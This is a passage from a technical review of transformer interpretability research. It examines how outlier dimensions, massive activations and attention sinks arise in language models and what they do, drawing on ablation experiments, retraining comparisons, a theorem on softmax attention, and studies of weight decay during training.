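Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the result and looked for an explanation. Removing the two coordinates lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Many of BERT's attention heads normally concentrate on punctuation and on the marker tokens that BERT places at the beginning and end of a text. In an example from the tenth layer, this concentration disappeared when the coordinates were removed.

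They also removed two outlier dimensions from a transformer for images, and the effect depended on the task. Its accuracy fell from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only from 98.6 to 98.5 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten. A network can therefore seem not to use a dimension because the test is too easy.

Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if removing it does at least five times the usual damage on a representative task, so no outlier dimension can be harmless to remove. Their results show that some coordinates whose removal is very damaging have extreme weights, but not how often removing a coordinate with extreme weights is damaging.

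### Eight models with outliers in the last layer

Macocco and colleagues define outlier dimensions by their median activation alone, so removing them could turn out to be harmful or harmless.

Macocco and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 text fragments from Wikipedia. For each fragment, a model received 100 words and had to predict the first token of the next word. The researchers then set all outlier dimensions in the last layer to zero and repeated the test.

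| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
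| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. A tiny fraction of the coordinates therefore accounts for a substantial part of the accuracy in six models, but the outlier dimensions of opt-13b and gemma-9b have little effect on it.

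The models with the largest outliers lost the least accuracy when those outliers were removed. The four outlier dimensions in opt-13b are on average 29 standard deviations above the mean, and the six in gemma-9b are 17 above it. In the other models, the average is between 9 and 12. Opt-13b and gemma-9b also had fewer outliers to remove, which may partly explain their smaller losses, but llama-8b lost 7.4 points when only 12 dimensions were removed.

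Accuracy also doesn't measure the whole effect. Without its outliers, opt-13b made about as many correct predictions as before, but it predicted 14 percent more distinct tokens.

This experiment covers only the final step, in which the model turns its last activations into predictions. Large coordinates in earlier layers may do something else. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outlier dimensions of opt-13b and gemma-9b could have a role similar to massive activations. These are also the only two models whose last layer doesn't have many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it.

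### How a few coordinates favour common words

To predict a token, the model multiplies its last-layer vector $h$ by the output matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product for a token is its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the multiplication is a sum over coordinates, we can separate the contribution of the outlier dimensions $O$ from that of the rest:

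$$z_w = \sum_{j\in O} U_{wj}\,h_j \;+\; \sum_{j\notin O} U_{wj}\,h_j$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero subtracts exactly the first sum.

Suppose a single outlier coordinate always equals 10, and its column of $U$ has an entry of 0.5 for "the" and 0.1 for "States". The coordinate then adds 5 to the logit of "the" and 1 to the logit of "States", whatever the text. If the other coordinates add 1 to each logit, the totals are 6 and 2, and "the" is about 55 times as probable as "States". After the word "United", the other coordinates might add 2 to the logit of "the" and 12 to the logit of "States". The totals are then 7 and 13, so "States" is more probable even though the outlier still adds more to the logit of "the".

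In most of the models, the entries of $U$ in the outlier columns are more strongly related to word frequency than the entries in other columns. In pythia-12b, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logits of the words they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. When Macocco and colleagues set all but the outlier dimensions to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens across the 50,000 fragments, including "the" 15,272 times. Its predictions were correct 4.7 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent when they kept 36 random coordinates instead.

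A model could avoid predicting "the" in the wrong place in two ways. Its outliers could change with the context and lower the logit of "the", or they could stay the same while the other coordinates outweigh them. To find out which happens, Macocco and colleagues selected tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States" in pythia-12b. When the model predicted "States", the other coordinates raised the logit of "States" enough to outweigh the outliers, which still added about 5 to the logit of "the". This is as much as the outliers typically add to a favoured word when the model predicts it.

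The outliers therefore act much like a constant bias toward common words. An easy test would be to replace each outlier coordinate with its median, which should do far less damage than setting it to zero because the bias would remain.

Removing the outliers weakens the model's preference for common words. In the intact pythia-12b, a word ten times as common in the text is about 22 times as common among the predictions. Without the outliers, it is only about 5.5 times as common. Some exaggeration in the intact model is normal because a model that always outputs its single best guess predicts "the" whenever "the" is slightly ahead.

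The other models don't all work this way. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to the words they seem to favour add up to almost nothing. In stable-12b, removing the outliers lowers accuracy by 19 points but makes the predictions less varied, so these outliers matter for some other reason.

Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted common words more often after losing its outliers, the reverse of what Macocco and colleagues found in other models. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the models and in how outliers were defined. Where the outliers were removed may matter even more. Puccetti and colleagues removed them throughout the network, which probably destroyed information about the context and left BERT to rely mostly on word frequency. Macocco and colleagues removed them only at the end, after the model had processed the context.

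### From use to origin

The ablations are good evidence that at least five of the eight models use their last-layer outliers to favour common words. The outliers may not have formed for this purpose, since a network can start using a feature that arose for another reason.

Saved copies of pythia-12b from different stages of training show how its outliers developed. After 500 steps, the model already overused words such as "the" and "of", but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference. By step 4,000 it had 38, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop in accuracy grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 5.4 points at step 64,000, although the number of outlier dimensions had fallen to about 20.

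The model therefore favored common words before the outliers appeared, and the outliers appeared before the model depended on them much. The outliers may have formed for an unrelated reason and gradually taken over an existing function. Training could equally have been developing them for that function from the start, with the benefit becoming measurable only later.

Puccetti and colleagues tested the origin of the outliers more directly by training three versions of a smaller BERT from the same starting weights. They then removed the outlier dimensions one at a time. In the ordinary version, the most damaging removal lowered the score on the sentence test by 12.7 points. In a version whose training text had many common tokens randomly replaced by rare ones, it lowered the score by only 2.4 points. They conclude that uneven word frequencies contribute to the outliers.

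This is suggestive, but the replacements also turned much of the text into nonsense, and the intact model was 2.8 points less accurate. The third version fits their explanation poorly. It had about a tenth as many separator tokens as the ordinary version, where they are among the most frequent tokens. If high frequency makes a network depend on outliers, removing them should have reduced accuracy by less, but the drop grew to 31.8 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

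Something other than the outliers' usefulness or word frequency must explain why they lie on single coordinates, because a rotated model would favour common words just as much. Possible explanations include the optimizer and the per-coordinate factors in normalization.

Macocco and colleagues traced some of the outliers' size to biases in the final LayerNorm. In pythia-12b, that layer has 39 unusually large biases, and 20 of them are in outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.3 expected under random placement.

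### Removing massive activations

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks by preventing the activations from forming in a trained LLaMA3 8B. They discarded the first layer's feed-forward output for the first token and kept it for every other token. The first token's vector is usually at least a hundred times as long as the others, but with this change it stayed within twice their length.

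A head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 percent of its attention on average. In the affected layers, 85 to 100 percent of heads had a sink in the intact model, and none did after the intervention. This is strong evidence that the sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on what this one block writes to the first token. But the block may write more there than the few largest coordinates, so the result doesn't show that those coordinates in particular are responsible.

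The intervention also ended what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression, in which a single direction accounts for nearly all of the variation in a layer. This result is less informative because a few enormous values dominate any measure based on variance. If the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens have vectors of length 10, one direction accounts for at least about 91 percent of the total squared length, wherever the other vectors point. Shortening the long vector removes the compression whether or not the network uses it for anything.

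In each of three models, Li (2026, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*) took the three coordinates with the largest massive activations and held them at zero or at their median in every layer and at every token.

| Model | Normalization | Attention to first token, intact | Attention to first token, clamped | Loss, intact | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
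| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the sinks collapsed and the attention that had gone to the first token spread out over the text, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. A head's attention was about as concentrated as an even split over 4 tokens before the intervention and over 47 tokens afterwards.

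Removing the outliers did not eliminate the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia. Massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2 and one layer before them in Pythia, so timing alone would have suggested that they cause the sinks in these models too. Li concludes that the mechanism depends on the architecture. In his account, models with RMSNorm and a particular way of encoding position create sinks through a few coordinates, while models with LayerNorm create them elsewhere.

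The three models clearly differ, but the reason is unclear because the only one that uses RMSNorm is also by far the largest and newest. The test used eight texts and only three coordinates per model, so sinks in GPT-2 or Pythia might depend on massive activations that are spread over more coordinates. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia-410m builds its massive activations in several stages. Blocking one stage reduced the compression, but they had to block all of them to eliminate it.

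The loss rose sharply in all three models, including the two that kept their sinks. These coordinates must therefore matter for something besides sinks, and we can't attribute the higher loss in Llama-3-8B to the missing sinks. Its loss was 14.1, while assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would give 11.8, so the intervention made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens.

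Part of the damage may come from normalization. In the earlier example, RMSNorm shrank the small coordinates of (100, 1, −1, 1) to about 0.02. If we set the large coordinate to zero before normalizing, the result is (0, 1.15, −1.15, 1.15), so the three small coordinates become 58 times as large. To separate the effect of removing the large coordinate from the effect of rescaling the others, one could zero it but still divide by the original root mean square, which would give (0, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02).

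Li also calculated how much a difference between tokens could temporarily grow if a head applied the same attention pattern repeatedly. A lower bound on the growth rose from 1.4 to 7.4 when the sinks in Llama-3-8B disappeared, which suggests that sinks limit this growth. But the calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks and everything else that happens between attention steps, so it's unclear how much the limit matters in the real network.

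### When ablation and retraining disagree

Training adjusts all of a network's weights to one another, so if we remove a part afterward, the rest still operates as though it were there. A network trained without that part can learn to do the same job differently. Ablation can therefore show that a network depends on a part that an equally good network wouldn't need.

Kovaleva and colleagues removed two outlier dimensions from BERT, which developers usually train on general text first and then fine-tune for a task. Removing both after fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a sentence test by 27.9 points, while removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points. However, even a BERT with random weights can learn such tasks fairly well during fine-tuning, so the small loss doesn't show that the outliers were unimportant for the original training.

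Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, made a more controlled comparison using networks that label sequences. Each input was a simulated genome with 4,096 positions, and the network had to decide which of two ancestral populations each position came from. The first of the network's nine convolutional blocks covered only 9 positions, and all nine together covered 2,049.

Tian measured the value of the eight long-range blocks by deleting them from a trained network and by training a network that had only the first block. He repeated these measurements with several kinds of normalization.

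| Normalization at test time | Accuracy lost by deleting the blocks | Accuracy lost by training without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 points | 37.4 points | 1.1 |
| Within each position | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| Fixed averages from training | 46.6 points | 36.9 points | 1.3 |
| Over the whole sequence | 41.7 points | 4.2 points | 9.8 |
| Over the whole sequence and groups of channels | 41.0 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 |

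Deleting the blocks from a trained network seems to hurt performance equally severely in every row. But when normalization uses the whole sequence, a network trained without the blocks does almost as well as one trained with them.

This happens because the normalization itself carries information over long distances. Leaving out its learned factor and bias, it replaces the activation $x_t$ at position $t$ by

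$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. Wherever $x_t$ is zero, the result is $-\mu/\sigma$, which depends on the entire sequence. If a channel responds to one of the populations, this number indicates how much of the genome comes from it. The ancestry changed only about 0.3 times per genome on average, so most genomes came entirely from one population, and the overall proportion was nearly enough to label every position.

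Each block has its own normalization layers, so deleting eight blocks also deletes most of the places where the network gets this summary. The remaining block learned to produce output for the other blocks to process, and it can't replace them. A network trained with only one block from the start learns to use the normalization it has.

The two methods can also disagree about trends. In another comparison, Tian removed only the longest-range blocks and varied how hard the two populations were to tell apart. As the task became harder, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 79 to 28 percent with deletion, but only from 97 to 90 percent with retraining. Someone who relied on deletion would wrongly conclude that harder versions of the task require much more long-range convolution.

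The 41-point loss correctly measures how much the trained network depended on the deleted blocks. Tian describes the deletion results as overstating what the blocks contribute, which is true if we want to know whether the architecture needs them.

Transformers usually normalize each token separately, so they lack this route between positions. When Tian added it to a transformer, accuracy changed by no more than 0.25 points, presumably because attention already connects all positions. But transformers, like other networks, can learn to do without a part they have never had, which is the more general reason for the disagreement.

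Removing the outliers from pythia-12b lowers its accuracy by 8.7 points. The intact opt-13b is only 0.3 points less accurate than the intact pythia-12b, and it barely uses its own outliers at the output. The two models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this result suggests that a language model can reach about the same accuracy without this mechanism. For example, a separate learned bias for each word in the output layer could produce the same preference for common words without any large coordinates.

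## Retraining transformers to prevent massive activations and attention sinks

The comparison between opt-13b and pythia-12b suggests that a transformer can work without outliers, but the two models differ in too many ways to show why. A better test is to train transformers that differ in one respect, such as whether they have another way to do what massive activations seem to do. Several groups did this between 2024 and 2026, and they disagree about whether the results suggest an artifact or a function.

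### An explicit bias in every attention head

Sun, Chen and colleagues first tested what massive activations do in a trained model. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero made the predictions useless, while setting them to their average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model relies on these values being large, but not on their slight variation from text to text.

They then traced how massive activations affect attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The attention score is the product of one token's query and another's key, and the head's output is an average of the values, weighted by attention. In LLaMA2-7B, most attention goes to the tokens with massive activations. These tokens add nearly the same vector to the head's output at every later position, whatever the text, so they act as a constant bias.

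If the network builds massive activations to get this bias, it shouldn't need them when the architecture supplies one. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\text{output} = \frac{e^{s'}v' + \sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{e^{s'} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s' = \frac{q\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q$ is the current token's query, $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query, and $s_j$ and $v_j$ are the score and value of token $j$. Softmax-1 is the special case where $k'$ and $v'$ are both zero.

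"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" describes training three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and one with explicit attention biases. All three performed equally well, but only the one with explicit biases had no massive activations. The extra token probably didn't help because it passes through the layers like any other token, so its keys and values still depend on its vector in the residual stream.

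Vemula counts this result as evidence that massive activations are an artifact, since they disappeared with no loss in performance. But the new model has explicit biases that replace them, so their disappearance doesn't mean they did nothing in the original. The experiment shows that a small model with explicit biases doesn't need massive activations, and it supports the idea that they act as biases in models without explicit ones.

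Removing $k'$ and $v'$ from the trained model would directly test whether they have taken over the function of massive activations. If the model's predictions collapsed, as LLaMA2-7B's did without its massive activations, the new parameters would be essential too.

Some evidence comes from larger models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned sink built into their attention, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that they have neither attention sinks at real tokens nor massive activations. Outlier dimensions remain, which fits the distinction between outlier dimensions and massive activations. However, GPT-OSS differs from other models in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

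### How an early block produces a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how massive activations form before trying to prevent them. In LLaMA2-7B, one early feed-forward block produces them. Blocks of this type, called SwiGLU, compute two linear functions of the input, pass one through a smooth nonlinear function and multiply the results. For the tokens in question, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, and for a few output coordinates the two linear functions are nearly parallel. The output is then approximately

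$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a large number and $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples every one of these outputs, which explains why they rise together in fixed ratios.

The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. That map turns almost any token towards $s$. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first. Near the end of the network, another block cancels these activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

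This is a convincing account of how LLaMA2-7B produces its massive activations, but other designs can produce them differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, most on 100 billion tokens, and changed one group of settings at a time. They measured perplexity, the share of heads with an attention sink, and the largest activation.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
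|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Context-dependent gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
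| Fixed gate on each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

GELU blocks, which don't multiply two linear functions, produced almost the same peak as SwiGLU. Even a network without feed-forward blocks reached 637, though its large values built up gradually over many layers. The type of block therefore affects how quickly activations grow but doesn't determine whether they do.

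### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

The baseline uses the pre-norm design, which normalizes the input of each block but not its output, so a block can add a value of any size to the residual stream. An extra RMSNorm on the output prevents this. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, no normalized coordinate can exceed 64 (the square root of 4,096) before the learned factors are applied. Adding the RMSNorm cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of heads with a sink almost the same.

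The value of 520 still exceeds the threshold of 100 for a massive activation, and the table omits the median that the definition also requires. The other two changes to normalization provide clearer evidence. DyT squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. The model with DyT had a peak of only 153 but more sinks than the baseline. Its heads still used the first token as a stable reference point, by some other means.

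Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss had the opposite effect. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this, the share of attention heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 percent, while the largest activation grew tenfold.

Together, these results are strong evidence that large activations are neither enough to produce attention sinks nor required for them. One model had fewer sinks than the baseline even though its peak activation was ten times as large, and the DyT model's sink rate stayed well above zero without large activations.

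Sun, Canziani and colleagues reasonably conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of the pre-norm design. They also call massive activations an artifact of particular normalization designs. That is harder to accept as a claim about function because, by their own account, massive activations in pre-norm models give normalization a nearly constant vector, which the heads use to form sinks. Li's ablation of Llama-3-8B supports that account, since the sinks disappeared along with the large coordinates.

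### Attention sinks as a way to switch off heads

Gates had the clearest effect on sinks. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a learned number, so a value near zero turns it off. When the gate depended on the token's current vector, only 4.5 percent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 202. The share of heads with a sink was 42.2 percent when the gate was a learned constant and 41.1 percent when it depended only on the token's position.

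As a control, the fixed gates show that adding a multiplication isn't enough to remove sinks, and that the gate has to respond to the context. A single context-dependent gate shared by all heads was also less effective, with sinks in 31.2 percent of heads, presumably because different heads need to be off at different times. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate. A head with nothing useful to add attends to the first token, whose value contributes little.

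Head size also matters. Shrinking heads from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the share of heads with a sink to 4.1 percent but raised perplexity to 11.3. The smaller heads may have lacked the capacity to form sinks, or the models may have learned less. A fairer comparison keeps the total size fixed by using more of the smaller heads. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0 percent had a sink and perplexity was 10.7. Small heads evidently make sinks less common even at the same total capacity, although model quality still differs.

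The researchers interpret the effect of training positions as a sign that sinks help heads focus on recent text. A head that needs only the last few words can give its remaining attention to the first token instead of to distant words. Leaving out the early positions also reduces the number of positions that contribute to the loss, so the researchers trained another model on positions 1,024 to 5,120, about as many as the baseline has. Only 8.0 percent of the new model's heads had a sink, so the smaller number of positions doesn't explain the drop.

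Another possible reason is that a head has few tokens to attend to at early positions, so there may more often be no relevant one. This would make an off switch valuable whether or not the head specializes in nearby words.

### A task that softmax attention can't do without a sink

Models with few attention sinks show that language modelling doesn't require many sinks under the conditions used to train those models. This doesn't rule out other tasks that require sinks, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) constructs one.

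Each input starts with a fixed token that carries no content. The other tokens contain random numbers, and a special coordinate marks one of them as the trigger. The network must output the average of the content tokens up to and including the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Heads in real models do similar things. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

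A network with a single softmax attention layer produces the output

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,Vx_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention it receives from position $i$, and $V$ is a matrix that is the same at every position. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the network makes almost no errors but still gives a fixed share of its attention, say 10 percent, to content tokens at some ordinary position.
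2. The output there must be nearly zero. The content tokens can't reliably cancel one another, because shortening the sequence leaves fewer of them and never reduces the softmax weight of those that remain.
3. $V$ must therefore map many content tokens to almost zero.
4. At the trigger, the network has to report the average of the same tokens using the same $V$. Two sequences that differ only in a token that $V$ has erased would produce nearly the same output, although the correct answers differ.

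The attention at ordinary positions must therefore go to the first token, which $V$ can map to zero without losing content. For any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a sufficiently accurate network gives that token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at every ordinary position.

This result covers every network of this kind that solves the task, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer or the starting weights. Ran-Milo also shows that a network can solve the task perfectly without attending to the first token if softmax is replaced with ReLU, which lets all the attention weights be zero at once. In models he trained on sequences of 16 tokens, the first token received nearly all the attention at ordinary positions with softmax and almost none with ReLU.

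The theorem for several layers is much weaker because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more ordinary positions. In a trained network with four layers of four heads, one head gave the first token almost no attention. So the theorem doesn't imply that sinks must appear in half of a language model's heads, and the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with few sinks don't contradict it.

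The proof also requires attention weights to add up to at least some fixed positive amount. This explains why gates and explicit biases make a difference, since they let a head reduce the contribution of real tokens to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same view of sinks through retraining, which makes it more credible because the two methods are so different.

Neither the task nor the proof involves massive activations. An ordinary value of 1 in one coordinate marks the first token. Vemula cites the theorem as evidence that massive activations serve a function, but it only supports a function for sinks.

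### Outliers as a volume control

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* proposes that large coordinates themselves serve to control the scale of the others by shrinking them during normalization.

Let $r$ be the magnitude of the outlier coordinate divided by the length of the vector. After normalization, the squares of all the coordinates average 1. The outlier accounts for a fraction $r^2$ of their sum and the rest for $1-r^2$. Suppose the learned factor that follows is $\epsilon$ for the outlier and 1 for every other coordinate. The root mean square of the result is then

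$$\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

If the other factors vary, the root mean square is at most this expression times the largest factor. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, the expression falls from 1 without an outlier to about 0.44 at $r=0.9$ and 0.14 at $r=0.99$.

A baseline model with 24.6 billion parameters has the small factor that this account requires. Its coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token, and the learned factor for that coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The network makes the coordinate large before normalization and almost eliminates it afterwards, which makes more sense if the coordinate's purpose is to shrink the others than if later layers need its value.

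Even a constant outlier can have a use that the learned factors can't replace, because it preserves information about the length of the rest of the vector. RMSNorm gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same output because they differ only in length. With a third coordinate of 100 added to each, the first two outputs are about (0.05, 0.07) and (0.10, 0.14), respectively.

The researchers tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens.

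| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, capped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, scaling vector before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

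Capping activations at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but with gated attention even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. This fits the view that gates perform much of the function of massive activations. It is weaker evidence that the remaining outlier dimensions matter, because the rise in loss was so small. A cap also normally blocks the gradient through any coordinate that reaches it, which could hurt training whatever the coordinate's function.

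The most revealing of these changes is the scaling vector, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before RMSNorm. A coordinate can then be moderate in the residual stream and large only inside the normalization. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, which already had gated attention, the vector reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. One of its entries grew to 7.19, and the factor applied to that coordinate after normalization was 0.06.

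This change could leave the computation the same. If every layer used the same scaling vector, with a 7 for one coordinate, the model would be equivalent to an ordinary one that stores that coordinate at seven times the size. In the real model, each layer has its own vector, which allows more flexibility, but the large value still appears inside the normalization. A smaller peak in the residual stream is therefore no evidence that the outlier's function has disappeared.

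The gate after normalization can rescale coordinates without any large value, and it gave the lowest loss in the table. The network no longer needed to suppress a coordinate after normalizing. In the larger model, the learned factor furthest from 1 was 0.73 instead of 0.004. The gate also raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8 in a model that uses 3 billion of its 24 billion parameters for each token.

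These results are good evidence that outliers rescale other coordinates and that gates can do this instead. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't explain why rescaling helps. The small differences in loss come from single runs and could be noise.

### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula tested a different explanation. Every layer uses the residual stream as a scratchpad, but the stream also has to hold the final answer. Massive activations might be a makeshift way to keep something stable in a vector that other layers keep changing. If so, a model with a protected place for its answer shouldn't need them there.

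His architecture has two streams. Each block reads mainly from the scratch stream $D$ and can erase part of it as well as add to it. A second stream $C$ collects the answer:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

A gate $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1 determines how much layer $\ell$ contributes, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. Blocks can add to $C$ but never overwrite it, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. With particular gate settings, the architecture reduces to a standard transformer, and Vemula checked that their outputs then match to within 0.001.

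He compared it with a standard transformer and with one that normalizes queries and keys, a change known to reduce outliers. A fourth model had a penalty six times as strong on contributions to $C$. These figures are for models with 290 million parameters.

| Stream used for predictions | Size ratio | First-token concentration | Layers with the same top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
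| Normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Separate answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Same, stronger penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The size ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the magnitude of the largest coordinate at the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

The answer stream still had an outlier, which was more concentrated on the first token than in the standard model. The stronger penalty increased this concentration. All four models had similar perplexity, between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula concludes that the network rebuilds massive activations wherever it reads its answer, which suggests they have a function.

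The result counts against the idea that outliers exist because one stream has two roles. It is much weaker evidence that outliers serve a function, because an outlier caused by the optimizer could also survive a change to the streams. Language models trained with Adam had outliers long before this architecture existed.

"Rebuilds" may also be the wrong word, because the outlier in $C$ could have been copied from $D$. $C$ is a weighted sum of copies of $D$, $P$ starts as the identity, and the outlier is on coordinate 22 in both $C$ and $D$. Starting $P$ as a random rotation would distinguish copying from rebuilding. A copied outlier would then be spread over many coordinates of $C$, while a rebuilt one might again lie on a single coordinate.

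The stronger penalty also has a simple explanation. If fewer layers add to $C$, it changes less between layers, so the same coordinate will more often remain the largest.

More fundamentally, these outliers hardly resemble massive activations. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,000 at the first of 1,024 tokens and 0.2 at all the others, roughly as in LLaMA2-7B. Its average is about 2.15, so its first-token concentration is about 930. Vemula's values are 1.01 for the standard model and 3.36 for the answer stream. An outlier with a concentration near 1 is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. The standard model therefore seems to have had no massive activation to remove.

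The models may have been too small or trained too little to develop one. The larger models had a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 41 of the 160-million-parameter models, which suggests they were far from fully trained. Vemula acknowledges the small scale and that he trained one model per configuration. Repeating the test in a model with clear massive activations would be much more informative.

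### Growth under weight decay

The studies so far mostly compare finished models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed massive activations throughout training. They ran controlled experiments on a model with 51 million parameters and measured checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They tracked the largest coordinate at the sink token rather than applying the usual thresholds for massive activations, which small models rarely reach.

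Its position depended on the random seed, as the symmetry argument predicts. In the 51-million-parameter model, it was coordinate 207 with one seed and 263 with another. In Pythia-410m, three seeds produced three sets of top coordinates with no overlap.

Weight decay controls how large activations become. McClendon and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even at a constant learning rate, although the massive activation only levelled off.

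They also trained models with different amounts of weight decay and found that the peak of the massive activation varied roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Quadrupling weight decay halves the peak. A simple balance can explain this. Suppose the optimizer's push on the relevant weights becomes weaker as the activation $m$ grows, in proportion to $1/m$, while weight decay pulls back in proportion to $m$. The two are equal when

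$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

for some constant $c$. McClendon and colleagues chose the $1/m$ to fit the measured peaks, so the peaks don't test it independently. But a push of this form also implies that, before decay matters much, the weights grow with the square root of time, and that is what they observed.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same tendency in models with 7 billion parameters, where removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 without improving perplexity.

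In Pythia, the raw gradients on the weights that produce large coordinates were far too small to counteract weight decay, but Adam's scaling made them large enough. This supports the earlier conjecture that Adam maintains outliers by compensating for their small gradients.

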